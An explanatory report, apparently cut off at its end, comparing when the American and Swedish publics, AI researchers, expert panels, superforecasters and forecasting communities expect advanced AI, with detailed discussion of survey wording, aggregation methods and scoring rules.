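# AI timelines: how public expectations differ from those of researchers and forecasters, and why

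## What is a timeline forecast, and who is being compared?

An AI timeline forecast is a prediction of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability, or of how likely it is to do so by a given date. Different groups give forecasts decades apart. In 2023 the Sentience Institute, a US nonprofit that surveys opinion about AI, asked a representative sample of American adults how many years away artificial general intelligence (AGI) was. The median answer was two years. That October, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers about a related milestone for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2047.

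The two surveys asked about different things. The public answered a question about AGI, which has no agreed definition, and people use the term for anything from a good chatbot to a superhuman mind. The researchers answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The surveys also collected and combined the answers differently, and the Sentience Institute left everyone who thought AGI would never come out of its median. Some of the 22-year gap between the two dates may therefore come from these differences rather than from what the two groups believe about AI.

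### The groups

Surveys of the public sample ordinary adults without regard to expertise. The Sentience Institute's survey on AI, Morality and Sentience (AIMS), which began in 2021, recruits respondents from commercial panels such as Ipsos and Dynata. It then gives more weight to answers from under-represented groups so that the sample matches the US census on age, sex, region, race, education and income. Weighting can correct only for those traits. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) gave the AIMS questions to a second sample from Prolific, a website where people sign up for studies, using the site's "representative" option. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the items. Of the Prolific respondents, 64% had talked with a robot or an AI, compared with 29% of the usual sample, but differences in age, income or exposure to AI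 did not reliably account for the gaps in attitude. The comparison shows that two samples of "the US public" can differ, but it is only indirect evidence about timeline forecasts because most AIMS items measure moral attitudes.

Researchers are people who publish on AI or build it. The largest survey of them is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Grace and colleagues ran in 2022 and 2023. For the 2023 round, they emailed 20,066 people who had published the year before at six leading AI venues, offered each $50, and received 2,778 responses, or 15% of the working addresses. The invitation described the topic vaguely to avoid disproportionately attracting people with strong views on the future of AI. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Respondents know the technology firsthand, but 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking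 AGI timelines* points out that working on one kind of algorithm doesn't necessarily make someone a good judge of how fast the whole field is moving. Grace and colleagues acknowledge much the same about their own respondents.

Mixed expert panels draw on more fields. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the panel targets the people policymakers would be most inclined to consult. The 339 experts in its first three rounds comprised 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, so LEAP's "expert" forecasts come mostly from people outside computer science. The panel pays each expert $2,000 for a full year of surveys. People with ties to effective altruism,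 a movement in which concern about advanced AI is common, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered. When Murphy and colleagues reduced this group's weight to 14%, the aggregate results barely changed.

LEAP puts the same questions to about 1,400 members of the US public. This group is unusual because most of its members had already taken part in the institute's earlier, more demanding studies. The median member spends 29 minutes on each survey, compared with ten or fifteen minutes for an ordinary opinion poll.

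Superforecasters earned the name through past accuracy. Most of them finished in the top 2% in some year of a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran in the early 2010s, and the rest did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Sixty of them sit on LEAP. Others took part in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast long-term dangers. Superforecasters have practice in turning vague impressions into probabilities. Their record mostly concerns geopolitical events over short periods, though, and 80,000 Hours doubts that it carries over to an unprecedented technology, about which many superforecasters know less than researchers do.

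Lab leaders, the heads and founders of the leading AI companies, differ from the other groups because no survey samples them. Their forecasts come from essays, interviews and posts, often without a definition or a probability. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That August Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected something one could reasonably call AGI in five to ten years, perhaps at the lower end of that range. Lab leaders see systems that no outsider has seen. They also raise money on the promise of those systems, and a person who expected little from AI would be unlikely to found such a company.

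### Ways of asking, and of combining the answers

The simplest way to get a forecast is to ask for a date. AIMS asks, "If you had to guess, how many years from now do you think that…?" and takes a single number. A respondent who writes "5" might mean that five years is the most likely figure, that AGI has an even chance of arriving within five years, or that five years is the earliest it could arrive, and the answer doesn't show which.

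Surveys of researchers usually ask for probabilities, in one of two formats. AI Impacts, the group behind ESPAI, used both for the survey's HLMI question. Half of the participants saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and said how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely, a format researchers call "fixed probabilities". The other half saw three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and gave the probability that HLMI would exist by the end of each, which is called "fixed years".

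Either way, the respondent gives three points on a rising curve that shows the probability that the event has happened by each date. A person with a settled view should give the same curve in both formats, but the fixed-years format yields later dates. For HLMI in 2023, the 50% point was 34 years away in that format and 17 years away in the other. Some people also struggle with the task. Grace and colleagues discarded answers from 206 participants whose probabilities fell over time, which is an error because the chance that an event has already happened can't fall as the date gets later.

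To produce a group forecast, ESPAI fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, averages all 1,714 curves year by year, and reports the year in which the average crosses 50%, which is 2047. This is a different quantity from the median of the researchers' individual dates. If one researcher gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives it 10%, their average is 50% in 2040, a view that neither of them holds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed researchers in 2019, instead took the median of each of the two numbers that determine a gamma curve's shape, a method less sensitive to extreme answers. On its data, both methods gave almost the same 50% year, but the group's curve rose more steeply under the median method.

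LEAP often fixes the date and asks for a quantity, such as the share of US work hours that people will do with the help of generative AI in 2030. Each panelist gives a median, which they think the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below, and two quartiles. They see a 25% chance that the outcome falls below the lower quartile and a 25% chance that it falls above the upper one. The group's median forecast is the middle value when all the panelists' medians are ranked.

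A spread of answers can therefore reflect each person's uncertainty or disagreement between people. On the work-hours question, the typical expert's own quartiles ran from about 9% to 28%, which measures uncertainty. The middle half of the experts' medians ran from 9% to 30%, which measures disagreement. Murphy and colleagues separate the two with a standard identity, in which the variance of the pooled beliefs equals the average variance within each person's forecast plus the variance between people's means. Suppose two forecasters each give even odds to AGI arriving in 2030 or 2050, while in a second pair one forecaster is certain of 2030 and the other is certain of 2050. Both pairs produce the same pooled forecast, but the spread is all uncertainty in the first pair and all disagreement in the second. Across LEAP's questions, the split was 49% uncertainty and 51% disagreement.

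Surveying more people does not reduce either kind of spread. It only makes the estimate of the group's average more precise, which is why ESPAI's published confidence band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 even though the researchers' forecasts were no closer together.

### People who answer "never"

Some respondents think AGI will never arrive. This answer can be ranked after every date but has no numerical value, and how researchers handle it can change a survey's headline result.

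Take ten invented respondents who say how many years away AGI is:

2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 20, 30, 50, never, never

With all ten answers included, the median is halfway between the fifth and sixth, 10 and 20, which makes 15 years. Without the two people who said "never", the median is halfway between the fourth and fifth of the remaining eight answers, 8 and 10. That makes the forecast 9 years, six years sooner, even though nobody has changed their mind.

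If a survey drops the fraction *q* of its sample that says "never", the median of the remaining answers is the date by which only (1 − *q*)/2 of the whole sample expects the event. Here *q* is 0.2, so only 40% of the group expects AGI within nine years. The distortion grows with *q*. If six of the ten had said "never" and the other four had answered 2, 4, 6 and 8 years, the median of all ten answers would be "never", but the median without the "never" answers would be five years.

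The AIMS median of two years is trimmed in this way. It covers only Americans who expect AGI at some point, and including the others could only leave the median unchanged or make it later. ESPAI includes people who answer "never", recording that answer as 100,000,000 years in 2023 and as the latest year any other respondent gave in 2022. But the gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, so it cannot represent the belief that HLMI has, say, a one in five chance of never existing. Zhang and colleagues warn readers to keep this in mind when interpreting the far end of their own curves.

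A cleaner solution is to ask two questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes how LEAP did this in its April and May 2026 round. LEAP first asked for the probability that most of its panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. It then asked in what year they would agree, assuming that they do. The experts' median answers were 80% for the probability and 2050 for the year, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. The two answers have to be combined. Someone who held exactly these views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and by 2065 at 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. They would therefore reach a 50% chance somewhere between those years, although headlines are most likely to report 2050.

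### Calibration and accuracy

Two standards apply once outcomes are known. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the things to which a well-calibrated person gives 70%, about 70% come true. Accuracy is how close the forecasts came to the outcomes, according to some scoring rule. The best-known rule for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score,

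(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that an AI system will pass a certain exam by the end of the year. If it passes, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it fails, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Some authors add the matching term for the event not happening, which doubles every score.)

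Because the error is squared, people get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and reports 70% can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they report 100% instead, the expected score worsens to 0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper", and LEAP uses such rules to award its accuracy prizes. ESPAI and ordinary opinion polls pay people for taking part, regardless of their answers.

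Good calibration does not guarantee a good score. Suppose five of ten events happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Another forecaster gives a 90% chance to the five that happen and 10% to the five that don't. This forecaster is slightly underconfident, and so less well calibrated, but gets a better score, 0.01, for telling the two groups apart.

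One event cannot show whether a person is calibrated. The combined ESPAI forecast in 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. If HLMI did arrive by then, the forecast would get a bad Brier score, but it could still come from a calibrated forecaster, because one in ten of the events to which such a forecaster gives 10% does happen. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. Even ten events are weak evidence. If a forecaster correctly gives each of ten unrelated events a 70% chance, between five and nine of them will happen about 92% of the time, so five or nine hits would not count for much against the forecaster.

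Fixed deadlines also add some noise to forecasters' scores. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an event that was forecast to happen by 7 July but happened on 14 July. A forecaster who gave it a high probability would score poorly, though most people would call the forecast nearly right. A full curve over time avoids this problem because it gives a probability for every date.

If AGI arrives, it will arrive only once, and forecasts of its arrival will no longer be useful by then. Researchers therefore score people on sets of questions that resolve sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* uses 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, and LEAP mixes short-range questions with long-range ones for the same purpose. Using these scores to judge long-range forecasts means assuming that people who do well on short-range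 questions also have better views about 2040. Murphy and colleagues intend to study whether this holds.

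## What does each group say when it is surveyed on its own?

In a 2023 survey, Americans who expected human-level AI gave a median estimate of five years until it arrived. In a 2024 survey, most Swedes said that AI would never do every job as well as a human. Researchers saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, which is much later than the American estimate but earlier than the Swedish answer of never.

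### The American public

The American figure comes from a one-time supplement to AIMS. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) surveyed 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023. It asked them to guess how many years from now "the first artificial general intelligence will be created", and asked the same about the first human-level AI and the first artificial superintelligence. Excluding respondents who answered "never", the median guesses were two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence.

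Pauketat and colleagues defined "robots/AIs", "large language models" and "sentience" for respondents, but deliberately left the three milestones undefined to capture what people themselves understood by the terms. Specialists usually think of AGI as roughly human-level and of superintelligence as well beyond human level. The public's median forecasts put AGI three years before human-level AI, and human-level AI in the same year as superintelligence. Many respondents therefore probably took "AGI" to mean something less than human-level AI, so the five-year figure for human-level AI is better to compare with researchers' forecasts.

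A similar question about sentient AI shows how a median like this can depend on which answers it includes. The AIMS team defined sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. Respondents could say that AI was already sentient, enter a number of years, or say that it never would be. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that 20% chose "already" and 10% chose "never" in the main 2023 wave. Among those who expected sentient AI in the future, the median was ten years. Counting the "already" answers as zero years lowers the median to five, which became the headline figure.

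Adding the "never" answers back would make the median later again, but only slightly. At least 45% of all respondents answered five years or less, and at least 55% answered ten years or less, so the overall median is between five and ten years. The AGI question used the same format, so its two-year median presumably also counts people who thought AGI already existed as answering zero.

The format had no option for people who didn't know. When the same team asked whether AI could ever be sentient and offered "not sure" as an answer, 38% chose it. Another 24% said AI could never be sentient, more than twice the share who had answered "never" to the question about years. Respondents also put the likelihood of sentient AI within the next 100 years at 64% on average, although nine in ten had either named a date or said that it was already here. People with no definite view seem to give definite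 dates when asked for a number. The AGI question also asked for a number, which is a reason to doubt how firmly Americans believed in AGI by 2025.

The Sentience Institute has since run AIMS twice more. In the November–December 2024 wave, Pauketat and colleagues found that 17% of the usual sample thought sentient AI already existed, 45% thought it did not, and 38% were unsure. In the Prolific sample, whose members had more experience with AI, only 11% thought it existed and 64% did not. Their February 2026 report still describes the public as expecting AGI, human-like AI and superintelligence within two to five years, but that range comes from 2023. The two-year forecast was made in mid-2023, and the date it pointed to, mid-2025, has passed. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions a further wave and another supplement in 2025.

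Other polls cover superhuman AI but not when people expect it to arrive. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked Americans how likely it was that AI would "eventually become more intelligent than people", with "it already is" as one of the possible answers. Pauketat and colleagues repeated the question in their supplement and counted "somewhat likely", "very likely" and "it already is" together as "likely". Neither poll yields a date, because someone who expects superhuman AI next year and someone who expects it in 2200 can both answer "very likely".

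Questions about whether AI is moving too fast are an even less direct measure of timelines, because someone who expects AGI in 2060 may find the current pace reckless, while someone who expects it next year may be happy with the pace. In the 2023 supplement, 49% of respondents said the pace of development was too fast, 30% said it was fine, 2.5% said it was too slow, and the rest were unsure.

### The Swedish public

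Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, drew a random sample of the Swedish population instead of recruiting from commercial panels. Between June and October 2024 they invited 4,046 adults to answer online and mailed a paper version to those who had not replied. Of those invited, 1,026 (25%) took part. The researchers warn that people interested in AI may have been more likely to respond.

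The survey's respondents first said whether AI development would produce machines able to do "all types of jobs as well as humans". Only those who said it would were then asked when, and they picked one of six periods, from less than one year to more than 20.

Of the 938 Swedes who gave usable answers, 71.6% said that AI would never reach this level. Another 13.1% expected it within ten years, 6.7% in 11 to 15 years, 3.1% in 16 to 20 years, and 5.4% more than 20 years away. The paper's abstract describes AGI as "projected beyond 20 years", but these results contradict that. Among those who expected AGI at all, fewer than one in five put it more than 20 years away, and the median answer was 11 to 15 years.

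Still, some 83% of them expected AI to bring very significant medical advances, and 57% expected those advances within ten years. Fewer, 28%, thought a very large rise in unemployment was likely within ten years, but that was about twice the share who expected machines to match humans at all jobs in that time. The last two results are consistent, because AI could put many people out of work long before it could replace everyone.

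The answers about superintelligence are harder to reconcile. About 34% of Swedes expected superintelligent machines that humans could not control, compared with 28% who expected machines that could do all jobs. These beliefs can both be true, since a machine could in principle outwit everyone and still be unable to do some physical jobs. But the pattern resembles the American one, in which people expected superintelligence to arrive together with human-level AI. People may judge each scenario separately rather than ranking them by difficulty, as researchers tend to do.

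Swedes also disagreed sharply among themselves. Fors Connolly and colleagues used a statistical model to sort respondents into groups with similar answers to five of the questions. Members of the largest group, 47% of the sample, had an estimated 11% chance of expecting uncontrollable superintelligence. For members of the next largest group, 42% of the sample, the estimate was 65%.

### How far apart are the two publics?

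The American median excludes people who said "never", while the Swedish results include them, which could explain part of the difference. A fairer comparison is the share of each whole sample that expected human-level AI within five years. In Sweden, 4.8% of respondents expected machines to match humans at all jobs in that time.

The published US median implies a minimum for the share of respondents who expected human-level AI within five years. If a fraction *q* answered "never", that share is at least (1 − *q*)/2 of the whole sample. It could be as low as 4.8% only if about nine in ten respondents had answered "never", and only one in ten did so for sentient AI. The handling of "never" therefore can't account for most of the difference.

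The wording is a more plausible cause. "All types of jobs" makes people think of nurses, plumbers and hairdressers, while "human-level AI" can mean a program that converses like a person. The Swedish survey's two-step format may also matter. Swedes had to say whether the event would happen before they saw any dates, whereas Americans could choose "never" instead of entering a number. Swedes who answered "will not" could also skip the follow-up question.

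Differences between the countries and samples could also contribute, though two of them seem unlikely to explain much. The Swedish survey took place a year later, after further progress in AI, which should have made people expect human-level AI sooner if it had any effect. Fors Connolly and colleagues chose Sweden partly because Swedes are among the first Europeans to adopt new technology, so general unfamiliarity with technology is not an obvious explanation. The two surveys differ in too many ways to show how much each factor contributes.

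### AI researchers

The researchers' figure of 2047 comes from the October 2023 round of ESPAI. Grace and colleagues asked about HLMI on the assumption that scientific work would continue without major disruption. That assumption favors earlier dates because it excludes delays from events such as war or economic collapse. People who answered the AIMS questions were not told to assume this, so they could allow for disruptions.

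Among members of the American public who expected human-level AI, the median best guess implies that it will arrive in 2028. The researchers as a group gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, so they considered a date close to the public's unlikely but possible.

Surveys of researchers also differ. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that the 2022 round of ESPAI put the 50% date for HLMI at 2060. According to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), which collects expert forecasts, Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey also gave 2060, for machines that could do almost all the tasks humans can. When researchers in the 2023 ESPAI considered whole occupations instead of tasks, their 50% date was 2116. The Swedish question was also about jobs, so it is closer to that version than to the one that produced 2047.

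All these figures are now old. The survey's leader wrote in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods that she had run another round in 2024 and that its results were "coming soon". The April 2026 review of forecasting methods still used the 2023 round for researchers' HLMI date. Researchers gave those answers less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, so the 2047 date may be a poor guide to what they think now.

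The same review suggests that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about their field's potential. If so, a sample without that bias would give even later dates, widening the gap with the American public.

### Forecasters

Metaculus is a website where volunteers post probabilities for future events and can revise them at any time. The site combines these into a community forecast. Its long-running AGI question is "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" In December 2023, the community's median answer was August 2032, according to the Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. Fors Connolly and colleagues recorded 2031 in April 2025, and *Futures with Digital Minds* gives 2033 for June 2025.

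The system must be tested and publicly announced, so an AGI that a company built and kept secret would not count. A forecaster could therefore expect AGI to exist before the date they enter. The AIMS question was only about when the first AGI "will be created".

Metaculus forecasts also depend heavily on which question one reads. In December 2023 the community expected a "weak" form of AGI in October 2026 and superintelligence about two years later. The Sentience Institute pointed out that this put superintelligence around four years before the community's separate forecast for AGI. This happened because each question has its own criteria, and those for AGI were in some respects harder to meet than those for superintelligence.

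On another question, forecasters gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The institute noted that the criteria required only that a machine pass a test with three human judges. If people ran 50 such tests, one lenient panel could be enough to meet them. The institute also wondered what incentive Metaculus users have to be accurate. These are reasons for caution about the exact year, but Metaculus at least defines the event being predicted. The forecast date for weak AGI, then about three years away, was the closest to the American public's date for AGI.

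A second group of volunteers gave a slightly earlier forecast. The website AI Digest invited people to predict AI progress during 2025, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the participants' median date for HLMI was 2030. The survey defined HLMI as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. ESPAI uses the same term, but this definition is easier to meet because it leaves out physical work and does not require machines to be cheaper than human workers.

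Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the survey as a way to track something like the worldview of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and then rapidly become more capable. A survey built around that scenario is likely to attract people who take it seriously. Both its respondents and Metaculus users chose to take part, and neither group represents forecasters in general.

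### AI safety leaders and security specialists

In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on risks to humanity's survival, surveyed its attendees. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* presents the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication. The survey defined AGI as a system that could "fully automate the vast majority (>90%) of roles in the 2025 economy", doing each job better and more cheaply than people. It asked respondents to consider whether this was feasible, regardless of how quickly employers adopted it.

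The respondents' median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and all fell between 2027 and 2045, so even the latest was earlier than the ESPAI date for HLMI. The 48 people who also named a year for a 25% chance gave a median of 2030. Several respondents said they gave later dates because the question included physical work. One would have answered one to three years earlier if it had covered only computer jobs, because robots seemed likely to be the bottleneck.

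Readers of the survey disagreed about why these answers differed so much from ESPAI's. One credited the definition, since "more than 90% of roles" is a more practical target than "all". Another replied that the respondents mattered more, because ESPAI had sampled authors at AI conferences, while the summit had brought together people already worried about AI. A third argued that this could affect timelines, since people who think AGI is far away are less likely to see AI safety as urgent, and so less likely to become leaders in the field. Another critic said the organizers had invited people partly for agreeing with a particular cluster of views within the field. An organizer accepted that the group was selected, as expected at an event on existential risk, but disputed how much the event's reading list had influenced the answers.

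The definition and the two years of AI progress between the surveys probably explain some of the difference. Who was surveyed also looks important. Two months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's broader expert panel about an AGI limited to non-physical work, and the experts' median was 2050. Leaving out physical work should have made their date earlier than the safety leaders', but it was 17 years later.

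Some people who don't work on AI safety also expect short timelines. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most of its respondents, many of them serving in the US government, expected "AGI-like systems" within a few years and superintelligence soon afterward. "AGI-like" is a looser standard than the safety leaders' definition, so this result is more comparable to the American public's answers about AGI, which was left undefined, than to a forecast of full automation.

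### The forecasts side by side

The medians below measure different things depending on the survey. The public medians are of people's single guesses. The ESPAI figure comes from the researchers' averaged curves. The safety leaders' figure is the median of the years in which each person saw a 50% chance. Calendar years for the public surveys are counted forward from the survey date.

| Group | Survey date | Milestone | Median | Source |
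|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | May–July 2023 | First AGI, undefined | 2 years (2025), without "never" | Pauketat and colleagues |
| US adults | May–July 2023 | First human-level AI, undefined | 5 years (2028), without "never" | Pauketat and colleagues |
| US adults | May–July 2023 | First artificial superintelligence, undefined | 5 years (2028), without "never" | Pauketat and colleagues |
| US adults | 2023 | Sentient AI, defined | 5 years (2028), without "never" and with "already" as zero | *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* |
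| Swedish adults | June–October 2024 | Computers or robots do all types of jobs as well as humans | Never; 11–15 years (2035–2039) among those who expect it | Fors Connolly and colleagues |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 | Grace and colleagues |
| Metaculus users | June 2025 | First general AI system devised, tested and publicly announced | 2033 | *Futures with Digital Minds* |
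| AI Digest forecasters | 2025 | AI better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 | AI Futures Project |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI able to automate more than 90% of roles in the 2025 economy | 2033 | *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* |

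## What happens when all groups answer the same question?

On most questions that experts and the public have both answered, the public expects slower progress in AI. In the separate surveys, by contrast, American adults named dates about twenty years earlier than researchers did. The largest comparison on shared questions comes from LEAP, whose panelists forecast measurable outcomes such as a score on a mathematics test or the share of taxi rides in driverless cars. Exceptions include a survey about the economy, in which the groups gave similar forecasts, and one about whether AI will have experiences of its own, in which researchers and the public named the same year. In a third, from 2017, readers of a news site expected human-level machines to arrive two decades earlier than AI researchers did.

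### How LEAP compares the groups

All LEAP panelists see the same wording, background information and rules for deciding the outcome, along with past data where they exist. For example, before forecasting the share of US work hours that would be assisted by generative AI, everyone saw an estimate that the share was then about 2%. Disagreements are therefore less likely to arise because some panelists know less about the present. But shared figures may also make the groups look more alike than they are, because people with no view of their own can stay close to the figure they are shown.

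Murphy and colleagues compared the groups on the first three survey waves, which covered AI progress in general, AI in science, and the adoption of AI across society. Not everyone on the panel answered every survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The public panelists came from CloudResearch Connect, a paid-study website, and earned $8 per survey. Murphy and colleagues weighted the public's answers to match the US population on age, gender, race, income, education and political party. They applied the weights to the medians but not to the significance tests.

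The comparison uses 14 questions on which it is clear which answers mean more progress. It leaves out questions such as employment by sector, because jobs could either rise or fall during fast progress in AI. Many of the 14 questions covered several years, and some called for a median and two quartiles for each year, so they produced 68 forecasts in total. Murphy and colleagues tested whether the public's answers to each one tended to rank above or below the experts'. The public expected significantly less progress than the experts on 48 of the 68 forecasts (71%) and significantly more on 14 (21%). The groups did not differ significantly on the other 6 (9%).

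The 68 pieces of evidence are not independent. Six come from the question on driverless cars and nine from a question on drug discovery, so a topic with many dates counts for more than a topic with one. Still, the public expected slower progress across several different subjects. The figures below are medians, except for the last two rows, which are averages.

| Outcome | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
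| Best AI score on FrontierMath by the end of 2030 | 75% | 50% |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars in 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2027 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| The same share in 2040 | 25% | 15% |
| Chance that AI's impact by 2040 at least matches that of electricity or cars | 63% | 43% |
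| Weight on a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030 | 23% | 26% |

Most of the 14 questions depend on what people and companies do with AI as well as on what AI can do. A person who expected very capable AI soon, but thought employers and regulators would be slow to accept it, would give low figures for work hours and driverless taxis. Expectations of slow adoption can't explain the gap on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that might each take a PhD student several days, because the score depends only on the models. The best score at the time of the survey was 19%, and 23% of experts but only 6% of the public expected it to reach at least 90% by the end of 2030.

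Some people may also have used their forecasts to express what they would like to happen, a risk that Murphy and colleagues acknowledge in surveys of this kind. The public is less hopeful about AI. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists in spring 2026 about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, 42% of the public expected it to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. LEAP's accuracy prizes give panelists a reason to report what they believe, but nobody has measured how well the prizes work on this group. Low effort is a less likely cause, since members of the public gave similar answers whether their forecasting records in other studies were good or bad.

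### How much the groups overlap

Medians can make two groups look further apart than they are. The experts' median for work hours is almost twice the public's, yet many members of the public gave higher forecasts than many experts. Murphy and colleagues measure this overlap with a statistic called Cliff's delta,

δ = P(*X* > *Y*) − P(*X* < *Y*)

where *X* is the forecast of a randomly chosen expert and *Y* is that of a randomly chosen member of the public. It equals 1 if every expert's forecast is higher than every public forecast, −1 if every one is lower, and 0 if neither group tends to be higher.

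Suppose three experts expect driverless cars to provide 10%, 20% and 40% of ride-hailing trips in 2030, and three members of the public expect 5%, 12% and 29%. There are nine ways to pair an expert with a member of the public. The expert's figure is higher in six pairs and lower in three, so δ = (6 − 3)/9 = 0.33.

Those six figures are the actual lower quartile, median and upper quartile of each group's forecasts. With everyone's answers included, δ was 0.26. If no two people gave the same figure, the expert's forecast was higher in 63% of pairs and the public's in 37%. For work hours δ was 0.29, and across all comparable forecasts it was 0.16, or 58% of pairs against 42%. Someone guessing from a single forecast whether an expert or a layperson made it would do only a little better than chance.

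Experts and the public differ more in their high estimates of AI progress than in their low ones. Panelists' lower quartiles for driverless trips in 2030 had a median of 8% among experts and 5% among the public. For upper quartiles, the medians were 35% and 20%. Cliff's delta, which measures the difference between the two groups' answers, rises from 0.12 for the lower quartiles to 0.35 for the upper ones.

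One reason the public expected less progress is that its members gave narrower ranges. Uncertainty within each person's forecast makes up 49% of the total variation among experts but only 37% among the public. Some of the 48 forecasts on which the public expected less progress were upper quartiles, so they partly reflect how wide a range people gave. But the public also gave lower medians for driverless cars, work hours and FrontierMath, so narrower ranges explain only part of the difference.

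### Superforecasters and kinds of expert

Superforecasters were closer to the experts than the public was. They did not differ significantly from experts on 69% of the forecasts, expected less progress on 26% and expected more on 4%. Cliff's delta between superforecasters and experts was about 0.1. On driverless cars, though, the superforecasters' median was 8%, below both the public's 12% and the experts' 20%. On drug discovery, their median for 2040 was 45%, well above those of both other groups.

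By 2026 the superforecasters no longer looked like the more cautious group. In the spring wave they expected both AGI and an important software milestone a few years before the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in the next wave they gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, while the experts gave 62%. These questions differ from those asked in 2025, so the answers alone don't show that superforecasters changed their minds. But on a question that LEAP repeated, superforecasters had raised their forecasts by more than experts had.

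Different kinds of experts gave similar answers. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, AI company employees and policy specialists in pairs, and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%. Chance alone would produce about 5%. The forecasts did not reflect economists' reputation for doubting rapid progress or AI company employees' reputation for expecting it. However, each group had only about 70 to 120 members, so the tests could have missed moderate differences.

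### Where the public expected more

On the drug question, respondents estimated what share of sales revenue from recently approved drugs would come from drugs discovered with recent AI methods. The public's median was higher than the experts' for 2027, the groups did not differ significantly for 2030, and the public's median was much lower for 2040. The experts' median for 2040 was almost sixteen times their median for 2027, while the public's was six times as high.

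A plausible reason is that a new drug spends years in trials before it goes on sale. Experts who know this would expect few AI-discovered drugs on the market by 2027, however good the AI is, and many more once the trials are over. People who don't know this might expect steadier growth. This question accounts for 4 of the 14 forecasts on which the public expected more progress than the experts.

The other exception is the "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any software engineer and develops cures for cancer on its own. The public gave it 26% on average and the experts 23%. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that these figures are estimates of the share of panelists who would choose that scenario in 2030, not of how likely it was. The difference is small, but the samples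 are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

The public was more conservative than experts on another of LEAP's questions, which compared AI's impact by 2040 with that of past technologies. On its scale, credit cards are a "technology of the decade", electricity is a "technology of the century" and the printing press is a "technology of the millennium". The public gave AI a 22% chance of reaching at least the "millennium" level, while experts gave it 32%. In spring 2026 the public was still the most conservative of the three groups on this scale. This question is as sweeping as the scenario question, so the result counts against the idea that the public is bullish about sweeping stories and cautious about numbers.

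### When the question asks for a year

Most of LEAP's early questions were about how far AI would get by a set date. The April and May 2026 wave also included questions about when AI would reach particular levels, so it is easier to compare with ordinary timeline surveys.

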